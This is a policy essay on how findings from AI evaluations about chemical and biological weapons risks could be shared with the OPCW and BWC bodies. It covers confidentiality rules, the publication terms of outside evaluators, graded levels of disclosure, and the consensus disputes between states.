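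Other people worried that the article was a hazard because it drew attention to the idea. Withholding the molecules could not prevent this, and the researchers acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. Publishing the general result was probably right. A small company had obtained it in an afternoon with technology that many others had, so a malicious group could well have thought of it independently, and regulators and the OPCW benefited from an early warning.

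The authors had to judge for themselves how much to publish, which works poorly as a general system. Suppose ten laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish in full. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 65 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse. An agreed rule on what to leave out would reduce the risk, and so would an office that researchers could consult before publishing.

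The OPCW may soon have to handle similar results. In recommendation 14, its AI group proposes that the secretariat explore using AI to study chemicals related to known chemical weapons, including new ways to make these weapons from uncontrolled substances (OPCW, 2026). This would help the organisation prepare for future threats, but the results would be among the most hazardous information it holds. Before the work starts, the OPCW should decide who may see them.

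### The OPCW's rules for secrets

The CWC has a Confidentiality Annex because chemical companies would not have accepted inspectors without one. A government can designate the information it supplies as confidential. The OPCW's Director-General can do the same if disclosure might harm the country concerned or the working of the treaty. The OPCW classifies confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, depending on how much damage a leak could do.

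Staff may see confidential material only if they need it for their work. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If the Director-General suspects a breach, he or she must investigate and can waive the immunity from prosecution that international officials usually have. A separate commission deals with disputes between countries over confidentiality.

An AI finding could fit into this system, but a developer probably could not submit it directly. The Annex gives States Parties the right to designate information as confidential, so a developer would have to give the finding to its national authority, as chemical companies do. The authority would then choose a classification and forward the finding. A government could first test the procedure with a harmless finding.

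The system works well for commercial secrets, which it was partly designed to protect, but it is less suitable for information hazards. The Annex requires the secretariat to give all members certain data they need to be confident that others are complying, even if the data is confidential. AI findings are not on the list of such data, but members might still demand to see any that bear on compliance. A classified document can therefore be kept from the public but still be available to more than 190 governments, which is far too many for hazardous details.

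Confidentiality rules don't prevent every leak. In 2018 Dutch authorities stopped Russian military intelligence officers who were trying to hack the computer network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from a car parked nearby. In 2020 an inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over an investigation in Syria. An institute should therefore send the OPCW only findings that would not help anyone make a weapon if they leaked, even if the leak would be embarrassing or damaging.

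### What the ISU can receive

The BWC has no counterpart to the Confidentiality Annex. The UN webcasts many of its formal meetings and publishes automatic transcripts of some, including the August debate on conflicts of interest. Working papers are generally public. Delegates can speak more freely in informal drafting groups, which are closed, but these groups exist to negotiate text.

The ISU already receives restricted material. Countries choose whether to publish their annual confidence-building reports or show them only to other members, and the ISU keeps the restricted ones on a password-protected part of its website. At the 2006 Review Conference, members agreed that nobody may circulate these reports further without the permission of the country that wrote them.

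The ISU is part of the UN Secretariat, so the UN's general rules on sensitive information also apply to it. The Secretary-General's 2007 bulletin sets two classification levels, "confidential" and "strictly confidential", and covers documents that outsiders send in the expectation of confidentiality. An AI safety institute could therefore send the ISU a confidential note without any change to the treaty.

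If the ISU's staff keep the note to themselves, five officers know about a danger they cannot act on. If they put it on the restricted website, up to 189 governments can read it, including some that an institute's own security agencies worry about most. The BWC has no smaller group with authority to receive secrets on the members' behalf. The proposed Reporting Committee could become one, but its draft rules contain no procedure for secret documents.

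Good security also takes money and staff. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a digital key to public AI models and used it to run up a large amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening its staff had left by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. The ISU is small and would have trouble doing the same, and its location in the UN's Geneva headquarters makes it an obvious target for spies.

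For now, the ISU should accept restricted notes only if the institute is willing to let every member government read them. Institutes could still share some useful findings this way. For example, an institute could name a model to governments without naming it in a webcast meeting.

### The terms for outside evaluators

Agreements with outside evaluators give some idea of what developers might accept from a treaty body. In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and let them use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions but can require narrow redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

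These terms apply to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. SecureBio's findings would interest BWC members most, but it has less freedom to share them than METR does.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participants: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. One of the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessments in September was that it should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

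The details vary between evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
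| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on the missing material | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other limits | None stated for its highest-level conclusions on risk | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff say | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

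The right to discuss redactions is the most useful part of these agreements for a treaty body. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and considers it essential. A diplomat who learns that an evaluator had to omit the main evidence for a conclusion knows how cautiously to treat that conclusion. Without this right, the diplomat could not tell a report whose best evidence was removed from one that never had any.

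METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the undisclosed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust METR's judgement on these because they can't examine the evidence themselves.

A treaty body could also copy the two levels of disclosure in Transluce's agreement, under which the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete findings and the public gets a redacted version. For example, a developer could let two independent scientists read a full biological evaluation and confirm to BWC members that the public summary is fair, so the ISU would never need to hold the full version.

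The ban on publishing results about internal models would be a serious problem for early warning. A developer may use a model for months before selling it, and during that time an evaluator bound by the ban could tell a treaty body nothing. The ban would be easier to justify if the developer had to tell a government, but Transluce's terms only require the developer to tell the board committee.

Delay is much easier to accept. OpenAI needed at most 18 days to replace the GPT-6.2 Astra variant that SecureBio had warned about. One case can't set a rule, but it suggests developers can fix some safeguard problems within a few weeks. A treaty body could reasonably accept a delay of 30 days, with an extension if the developer explains why it needs one. An open-ended delay would let a company wait until its next model made the finding irrelevant.

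Good publication terms also do little good if the evaluator has too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

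These new assessments mostly concern whether models follow their developers' intentions and how companies monitor them, not chemical or biological weapons. Terms for weapons findings would probably be stricter, since those findings would involve information hazards and possibly classified material as well as commercial secrets. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes its general confidentiality and publication terms for third-party testers, and treaty staff should read such terms before asking an evaluator for anything.

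### Telling competitors or one government

Developers already have a private channel for dangerous findings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information with one another. The agreement covers weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

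If Google finds that a new technique defeats its biological safeguards, it can use this channel to warn OpenAI before attackers try the technique on OpenAI's models. It makes sense to tell the companies first because they can fix their models. But treaty bodies and most governments are not members, so a developer's closest competitor might learn of a dangerous ability months before any BWC delegation does.

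The Forum could publish an annual summary for treaty bodies. It might give the number of warnings about biological and chemical misuse, the general kinds of problem, and how many of the problems the companies had fixed. Combining the members' reports would protect each company, although with only six members, readers might guess which one a striking detail came from.

A recent case shows what happens when developers tell one government about their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages and payments secret, and informed the US government. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and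 OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

Restricting the details was sensible because a published attack could harm people everywhere before anyone had replaced the weak systems. But other countries rely on much of the same cryptography. Unless somebody told them privately, their governments learned from the news that American companies and the US government knew of weaknesses, but not what those weaknesses were. Other BWC members would be in the same position if a developer told only the US government about a model's dangerous biological abilities.

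The comparison with computer security has limits. Once engineers replace a weak cryptographic system, knowledge of its weakness loses most of its value. A developer can restrict a dangerous model, but nobody can repair human biology, so some biological findings will stay hazardous. It is also clearer who should hear about a technical flaw than about a biological hazard. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, it may in some circumstances inform a limited set of bodies inside and outside the United States, including the computer emergency response teams that many countries have.

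OpenAI names kinds of foreign recipients in advance under that policy, though it does not commit to strict publication deadlines, which limits the policy's openness. Developers could adopt a similar policy for weapons-related findings and list the OPCW, the ISU or national contact points as possible recipients. Their staff would then know whom to call in an emergency.

### How many governments to tell

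The case for sharing very little rests on the fact that nobody can take information back. If a hazardous finding went to all 189 BWC members, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it within a year, the probability of at least one leak would be about 85 per cent. With five recipients, it would be about 5 per cent. The real figures are unknown and some governments are much more careful than others, but the risk clearly rises with the number of recipients.

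A member government with a secret weapons programme could use the finding, which might be worse than a leak. Members distrust one another, so many would suspect others of doing this. Developers might also stop consenting to testing. It seems reckless to accept these risks to inform treaty offices that cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

However, secrecy leaves most countries uninformed about products people use on their territory. The countries in the international network of AI safety institutes, together with China and India, make up about a fifth of the BWC's membership. The other 150 or so members have the same duty of prevention, but they cannot judge whether to tighten checks on laboratories or DNA suppliers if only a few governments know what current models can do.

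Keeping an evaluation finding secret also works badly when the model is already on sale. An attacker can try the model directly, while a health ministry has neither the staff nor the permission to run a proper evaluation, so withholding the finding may handicap the ministry more than the attacker. Other people will also often make the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

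Both arguments are convincing, largely because they concern different information. The danger comes mainly from details such as a model's answers, a way around its safeguards or the exact step where it helps most. Governments that have not been informed mostly need to know that a problem exists, how serious it is and how sure the testers are. An evaluator can usually tell them this without revealing the dangerous details.

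### A ladder of disclosure

The choice is therefore how much of each finding to share. The table uses the earlier example of an institute that compared 80 beginners on a harmless laboratory task, and assumes the institute has run similar studies before.

| Step | What the institute shares | What a treaty body gains | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | How it recruits beginners, chooses tasks and measures success | It can judge the quality of this and other studies | What the institute does not test |
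| Trends | AI has helped beginners more in each of the last three studies | It can see whether the problem is growing | General attention to the danger |
| Pass or fail | A model now on sale has passed the level that the institute considers serious | It knows when governments may need to act | Possibly which model is most useful for misuse |
| Full results | With model A, success rose from 25 to 55 per cent, give or take 20 points | Its experts can check the conclusion | The model's name and the areas where it helps most |
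| Test content | The task, the instructions and the model's answers | Almost nothing that diplomats can use | Hazardous details and the test itself |

Institutes should share their methods with everyone, including in webcast BWC meetings. Adan and colleagues considered the exchange of evaluation standards very low risk. A careful reader might work out what an institute does not test, and a developer could tune its model to do well on what the institute does test. But an institute can describe its approach without listing its questions, and delegates need this background to understand anything else.

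Trends are also safe enough to publish in most cases, and they would suit the BWC's proposed annual science reports. The institute should combine results from several models, since a trend based on only two would reveal a lot about each. Publishing trends could draw attention to AI as a tool for misuse, as the 2021 article did, but newspapers and system cards already do this regularly.

A pass or fail result is the most useful thing an institute could send a treaty body quickly. It needs no long explanation if the institute has already published its methods and threshold. Its main drawback is imprecision, because a model that just misses the threshold gets the same result as one that fails completely. The institute could reduce this problem by stating how confident it is in the result.

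Leaving out the model's name may not hide its identity. If developers released only three important models that month, anyone can guess correctly one time in three. Repeated questions can also reveal a model's secret score. If the score is between 0 and 100 and a government may choose the threshold each time, it can ask whether the score is above 50, then above 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and so on. Four answers narrow the score to a range of about six points. The institute should therefore set the thresholds itself and announce them before testing.

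If the institute finds a problem in a model not yet on sale, it should normally tell its own government and the developer first, then tell members after the developer has fixed the problem or released the model. If the model is already on sale, the institute could send a members-only note through the ISU or the OPCW once the developer has had a short time to respond. Members should assume that such a note will eventually become public.

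Whether to share full evaluation results should be decided case by case. A treaty body can freely use results that developers publish, such as Astra's virology score. An unpublished breakdown by subject is more sensitive because it could show an attacker where a model is strongest. The OPCW could hold some full chemical results under its confidentiality rules if a government submits them. BWC members would do better to rely on two or three trusted people to read full results, at least until the Reporting Committee has a procedure for handling secret information.

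The steps do not always run from safe to dangerous. A full score on an old knowledge test may be harmless, while attackers could learn from a one-word "fail" on a safeguard test that a popular model is currently open to misuse. The institute needs to consider what a hostile reader could do with each finding, as well as which step it falls on.

Test content should stay with the people who run the tests, and neither treaty office would have a good reason to keep a copy. Sharing the questions would spoil the test, and the answers may contain the knowledge that the treaties are meant to keep out of weapons programmes. If outside experts need to check whether a task is realistic, the institute can invite a few with the right clearance to examine it on its premises.

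## Sovereignty, consensus and trust between states

Some governments may not want treaty members to receive an institute's finding, even if the institute has removed every secret and hazardous detail. They may distrust the country that sends it or worry about what others will do with it.

### Why governments might refuse a harmless finding

AI safety institutes answer to national governments. The US Department of Commerce, for example, runs both CAISI and many of the country's export controls. If CAISI told BWC members that a Chinese model gave beginners dangerous help, Beijing could reasonably suspect that the finding was meant to justify trade restrictions. Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese finding on an American model. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so this problem will affect nearly every important result. Both governments would more easily accept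 a finding from Singapore, but Singapore's testers would need the developer's cooperation to get past a model's safeguards.

Evaluation findings can also hurt countries that build no AI models. If tests show that AI helps beginners with a common laboratory technique, exporting governments might start refusing licences for the equipment that technique requires. A vaccine laboratory in a developing country could then lose its supplier, even if it has never used the chatbot tested.

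Some governments will worry that evaluation results will be used to accuse them of developing weapons. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists Russia's 2022 charges of biological weapons activity by the United States and Ukraine among the events that brought members back to discussing verification. Russia never proved the charges. In a dispute like that, a report that one side's AI models are unusually good at virology would be very effective propaganda, although it would not be evidence of a weapons programme.

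A state's beliefs about a rival can be dangerous even when they are wrong. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, suggests that the risk from AI and bioweapons may come more from perceptions than from actual capabilities. A precise finding could calm a nervous government, but a vague warning might make it more suspicious.

### The collapse of December 2024

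The BWC talks show how much one state's objection can block. In December 2024 Meyer, the Working Group's Chair, wanted members to recommend a Special Conference, an extra meeting between the regular Review Conferences. The conference would have set up two mechanisms in 2025, one for science advice and one for cooperation on peaceful uses of biology. Negotiators expected to work late into the night of Thursday 12 December. Russia then took a position that abruptly stopped the consultations, according to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024).

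The dispute was about how to read the 2022 decision that created the Working Group. By Meyer's account the next morning, the objection was that the group had to finish every item on its agenda before either mechanism could start. He warned that the mechanisms would then be "born old" and that developing countries would suffer most from the delay. He also apologised for having thought that the devil was only in the details, when it was in the room. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) prints the whole speech, which Guthrie thought was the most furious he had seen in international diplomacy.

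Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, disagreed with Russia's reading. Delegates spoke nearly 40 times, many to express regret and some to ask why the objection had come so late. By tradition, nobody names a country that objects in informal talks, so Belgium invited the objector to identify itself. Meyer closed the meeting without an answer, although Russia said afterwards that it had raised its nameplate to speak. The session did not adopt even a procedural report. The UN disarmament office's yearbook records only that one State Party objected (UNODA).

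The argument for finishing everything together is reasonable, because a country that cares most about verification might fear that the others will lose interest once they have their science body. But Russia could have made it months earlier, when the Chair still had time to design a different package. Two years later the BWC had neither mechanism.

### Objections since then

Russia's most persistent objection concerns observers. In 2024 it questioned whether intergovernmental organisations could officially present their views to the Working Group (CBW Events, 2024). *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) explains that the same issue has prevented every annual meeting since 2022 from discussing anything substantive. A formal briefing from an international body that tests AI would raise this dispute again.

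Russia also wants the text to separate voluntary steps clearly from obligations. Western European delegations think that "encouraging" countries to do something already makes it optional, and that adding "voluntary" might weaken the encouragement. They should probably agree to the word for AI findings, because no treaty rule now obliges anyone to share them and members are unlikely to accept more than a voluntary arrangement.

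Iran has slowed the talks in a different way. Guthrie wrote that in December 2025 Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it. Iranian and Russian ministers met a week before the August 2026 session and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC.

It would be wrong to blame only these two. In August 2026 the United States objected on several matters that affect a link with AI evaluators, as CBW Events reported:

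- **Outside funding.** The United States resisted letting a proposed trust fund for cooperation accept money from donors that are not States Parties, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute itself if the EU could not.
- **Geographical representation.** Niger proposed that the choice of scientific experts should reflect "equitable geographical representation". Many delegations supported this, and only the United States declined to join a consensus.
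- **The Tianjin guidelines.** The United States had argued for endorsing these in 2022 but now wanted to delete the reference to them.

The American delegation did not clearly explain its objection on funding, and Guthrie thought it looked like a change in national policy. The practical effect could be large, because the EU is an obvious source of money for teaching poorer members to read AI test results. The reversal on the guidelines also shows that a government's past support guarantees little. The United States turned against a short set of principles it had once championed, and another government could do the same to a channel for AI findings after an election.

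In February 2026, delegates could not agree on whether to name bodies such as the World Health Organization as partners of the science mechanism, according to CBW Events. It would be much harder for them to agree on naming a network of AI institutes that does not include China or Russia.

The oldest dispute is over access to technology. Article X of the BWC promises cooperation in peaceful biology, but *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each member decides for itself what that requires. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, while exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. In August a group led by India and Norway described the space for agreement as very slim. Members accepted a paragraph on restrictions that recalls statements from earlier conferences, and one of its two sub-paragraphs, but left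 the other open.

AI will probably make this dispute worse. Anthropic already restricts the version of its model with looser biology safeguards to approved organisations. A scientist whose country rarely gets approval could see this as another refused licence, and could see an institute's finding that the model is dangerous as an excuse for the refusal. Evaluators would face less suspicion if they also reported what the models can do for vaccine research and disease surveillance, and if developers published how they decide who gets access.

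### The American AI verification proposal

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed the Covid-19 pandemic on reckless experiments overseas, said many countries were continuing very risky research, and hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The announcement was a surprise because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification since.

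Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the idea. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the White House released no plan with it. Nobody outside the administration could tell what the system would check, what data it would use or who would run it. The Trench's account is the fullest of the proposal, and was written by a sceptic who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years.

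Two days later, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the initiative brilliant and said Russia was ready to take part, as Antonov reported for Reuters. Peskov also wanted to formalise it internationally, and TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted him as saying it had to be documented. He mainly praised the goal of ending the development of biological weapons, which the treaty already requires, so Russia had not agreed to let an AI system examine its laboratories.

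Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* argued that the United States and Russia had a chance to cooperate on controlling biological weapons despite the war in Ukraine, and that the December meetings in Geneva would test this. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged diplomats to use the opportunity, although he did not expect AI to solve verification. He suggested attracting the president's interest by proposing projects that would export American AI, such as tools to help poorer countries with biomedical research and their annual confidence-building reports.

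American diplomats briefed several countries on the plan before the December session, but the United States did not use the session to explain it in writing. One person who attended a briefing told The Trench that the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked substance. The United States then held a lunchtime side event on 15 December. According to the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the event would cover what AI is, how it can help combat biological weapons threats, and what this means for strengthening the Convention.

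Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. He said AI could:

- help countries complete and improve their confidence-building reports
- flag research that might be a problem
- monitor supply chains and detect an attack early
- help investigators work out who was responsible
- improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA

These are sensible uses, and several would be worth having even if members never agreed on verification. DiNanno said only that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", and his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. Officials from the departments of War, Health and Energy then described more applications. According to The Trench, they sidestepped an NGO representative's questions about how to prove that an AI verification system works and how to maintain confidence in it. On the same day, Russia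 blocked the agenda of the annual meeting.

The United States seems to have submitted no text on the system since then. It held two more side events on AI in 2026, but in the negotiations it mostly tried to narrow the discussion of verification. In February it proposed that a future group on verification focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction, while many delegations wanted wider coverage. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

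Specialists have doubts beyond the lack of detail. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, which Emma Ohlson of Pace University read to a UN committee, argued that AI can spot patterns and anomalies but cannot replace political will. She wanted governments to decide what verification is for before choosing the tools. This is the right order because a system for finding careless laboratories would look very different from one for finding secret weapons programmes. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, describe ideas for AI in BWC verification as largely untested and sometimes politically contentious, and found more promise in modest uses, such as checking a country's own reports for inconsistencies.

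### Checking countries and testing models

The American proposal would require very different things of governments than the proposed links between AI safety institutes, developer evaluations and treaty bodies, though the two are easy to confuse because both bring AI to the BWC.

| | AI to check compliance | Telling members what AI models can do |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A country's behaviour | A product's abilities |
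| Data | National reports, trade records, publications, satellite images | Results from institutes and developers |
| If the result is wrong | An innocent country faces suspicion, or a weapons programme escapes notice | Governments worry too much or too little about a model |
| Agreement needed | Who runs the system, what it may see and what happens after a warning | None for a voluntary briefing |

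False alarms are a serious problem for using AI to identify countries with secret weapons programmes. Suppose that three of the BWC's 189 members had such programmes, and that an AI system would flag 90 per cent of guilty countries and 5 per cent of innocent ones. It would flag about three guilty countries and nine innocent ones, so roughly three warnings in four would be wrong. A human analyst could identify some of the false alarms, but flagged governments would object before the analyst had finished.

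The data would also be uneven. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that 74 of the 113 countries that submitted confidence-building reports kept them restricted. A system that used only public reports would therefore have reports from 39 countries, about a fifth of the membership, and would tend to flag open countries because it would have more data on them. The article also says governments would probably reject "black box" judgements and resist a system controlled by one country or company. It recommends a one-year voluntary trial with public information and a right of reply for any flagged country.

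Briefings on AI models avoid most of these problems because states don't have to hand over data about their laboratories. A result about a national champion will still annoy its government, but a delegation can hear that a model helps beginners without anyone suggesting that its own country has broken the treaty.

Combining AI briefings with discussions of AI verification could harm the briefings, which are the easier of the two. A government that dislikes verification may oppose a briefing if it thinks the briefing will lead to verification. Organisers should hold the two separately, and say at the start of a briefing that no result will count as evidence about a country's compliance.

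AI evaluators could still help with verification by testing such a system before anyone used it on real countries. They could give it invented countries, some with hidden weapons programmes, and publish how often it was wrong. If the United States wants a system that everyone can trust, it could start by inviting evaluators from China, India and Brazil to design the test with its own evaluators.

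### Countries that cannot check the results

About 150 BWC members have no AI safety institute. If Britain told them that a popular model gives beginners substantial help with laboratory work, Ghana's health ministry could spend scarce money on tighter laboratory controls or ignore the warning, but it would have no good way to check whether Britain was right. The ministry could fairly object to this, and reassurance from the institute that sent the finding wouldn't answer the objection.

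Twinning would pair an institute with a country that has none. An official from the partner country might spend several months with the testers, then advise colleagues on new findings. Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network and would be a natural partner for its neighbours. Its involvement would also make twinning look less like instruction from the richest countries. The main risk is that the trained official takes a better-paid job with a developer, so institutes would be wise to train at least two.

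Demand for training is high. In 2024 more than 2,400 people from over 100 countries applied to the UN's Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship, and 20 young scientists from developing countries took part. UNODA could add a short course on AI evaluation to the programme and offer it online to good applicants who aren't selected. Online training would cost much less than a new institute and reach many more countries, but it would not give them the means to repeat a test.

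They need computing power for that. Smith and colleagues want BWC members to treat digital capacity as part of their cooperation under Article X, which would give poorer countries a treaty-based reason to ask for help. A shared testing centre is more realistic than dozens of national ones. If it cost USD 3 million a year and 12 countries split the cost equally, each would still pay USD 250,000, at least 250 times what most BWC members contribute to the Convention. Outside donors would have to pay for much of it, and the United States wants to keep some of those donors out of the trust fund.

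Computing power is most useful for testing open models, because the centre would also need the developer's permission to test a closed model without safeguards. Fluegel's idea of spreading American AI tools could also help countries with their research and paperwork, but they would then depend on American technology to check findings about American models.

Joint testing does the most to build trust, and the OPCW already does something similar with chemical samples. It relies on member-state laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. In 2024, 62 laboratories from 40 countries took part in its tests and practice exercises, according to UNODA. At the end of that year, it had 33 approved laboratories in 25 countries, including Russia, China, Iran, India and the United States, with at least one in every region. A government that distrusts an American laboratory can look at results from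 a laboratory in another country.

AI evaluators could copy this with an open model and a harmless test. Institutes in Britain, China and Kenya might agree on the questions and settings, run the test separately and publish their scores on the same day. If the scores matched, a country without an institute would have much better reason to believe them. If they differed, diplomats would probably learn more from the explanation than from a single, confidently stated score. Such a test would not cover the most sensitive findings, but a record of honest agreement on harmless ones would make a later warning easier to believe, even if nobody could check it.

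### Ways round consensus

Governments that want to share findings regularly do not have to wait for every BWC member to agree. Each alternative has a price.

| Route | Who can start it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A vote by BWC members | A majority can call a Special Conference | Outvoted countries may ignore the result |
| A voluntary group | Any few governments | Rivals and poorer countries may stay out |
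| The OPCW | Its Director-General | It does not cover viruses and bacteria |
| The UN Secretary-General | The Secretary-General | The investigation powers cover only alleged use of weapons |
| The 1925 Geneva Protocol | Its members | It has no promise of technology sharing |

The Working Group must decide by consensus, but the general rules for BWC meetings allow votes. After the 2024 collapse, France prepared a declaration for countries that wanted a Special Conference, and Britain, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that one could be held if a majority, 95 of the 189 members, requested it. But BWC members have never settled a matter by voting, and most hesitate to start because they might lose the next vote. Breaking a 50-year habit over AI briefings would be strange, because governments can organise those without anyone's approval. A vote makes more sense for the science mechanism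 as a whole.

A voluntary group could begin within weeks. Ten governments with institutes could agree to publish a short joint summary of their findings twice a year and send it to every BWC member, and Russia could not stop them. However, many importing countries have long complained about the Australia Group, an informal club of governments that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological goods. An AI group of mostly rich exporting countries would remind them of it, especially if its findings led to new controls. The founders could reduce this suspicion by inviting countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia to help choose the tests, and by keeping export decisions out of the group.

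The OPCW is the easiest of these organisations to work with, and its members can vote when they fail to agree. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia opposed the decision and has rejected the work of the team set up to do this, but the team has continued. In 2024 it named Islamic State as the perpetrator of a 2015 mustard gas attack. So the OPCW can act over a powerful member's objections, although that member and its allies are then less likely to accept the findings. AI briefings are much less controversial than naming an attacker, and the Director-General should try to keep them that way by inviting testers from rival countries to the same session.

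The UN Secretary-General's investigations do not need the approval of the BWC's members, but they give no basis for monitoring AI models before an attack. The rules for these investigations are already in dispute, so stretching them to cover AI tests would be a mistake. It would be better for the Secretary-General to ask the UN disarmament office for a yearly note on published AI findings. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would make this decision.

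Moving to the Geneva Protocol would avoid some of the bargaining, because that treaty has no counterpart to Article X of the BWC. CBW Events considers this a simplification, since members would not have to balance a science mechanism against a cooperation mechanism. Countries that joined the BWC partly for its promise of technology would see the move as a loss of leverage. These countries also have the fewest AI testers, and they would have little reason to trust a new system that began by dropping what they cared about most.

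The United States and China could also start on their own. NTI urged Trump and Xi Jinping to begin filling the leadership vacuum on AI and bioweapons at their September meeting. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a commentary published a few weeks earlier, Lewis (2026) describes calls for an international agreement to control such uses of AI as "disconnected from reality". He may well be right about a binding agreement, given how the BWC talks have gone. A joint American and Chinese test of one open model would require far less, and other countries would find it hard to dismiss the result as propaganda from either side.
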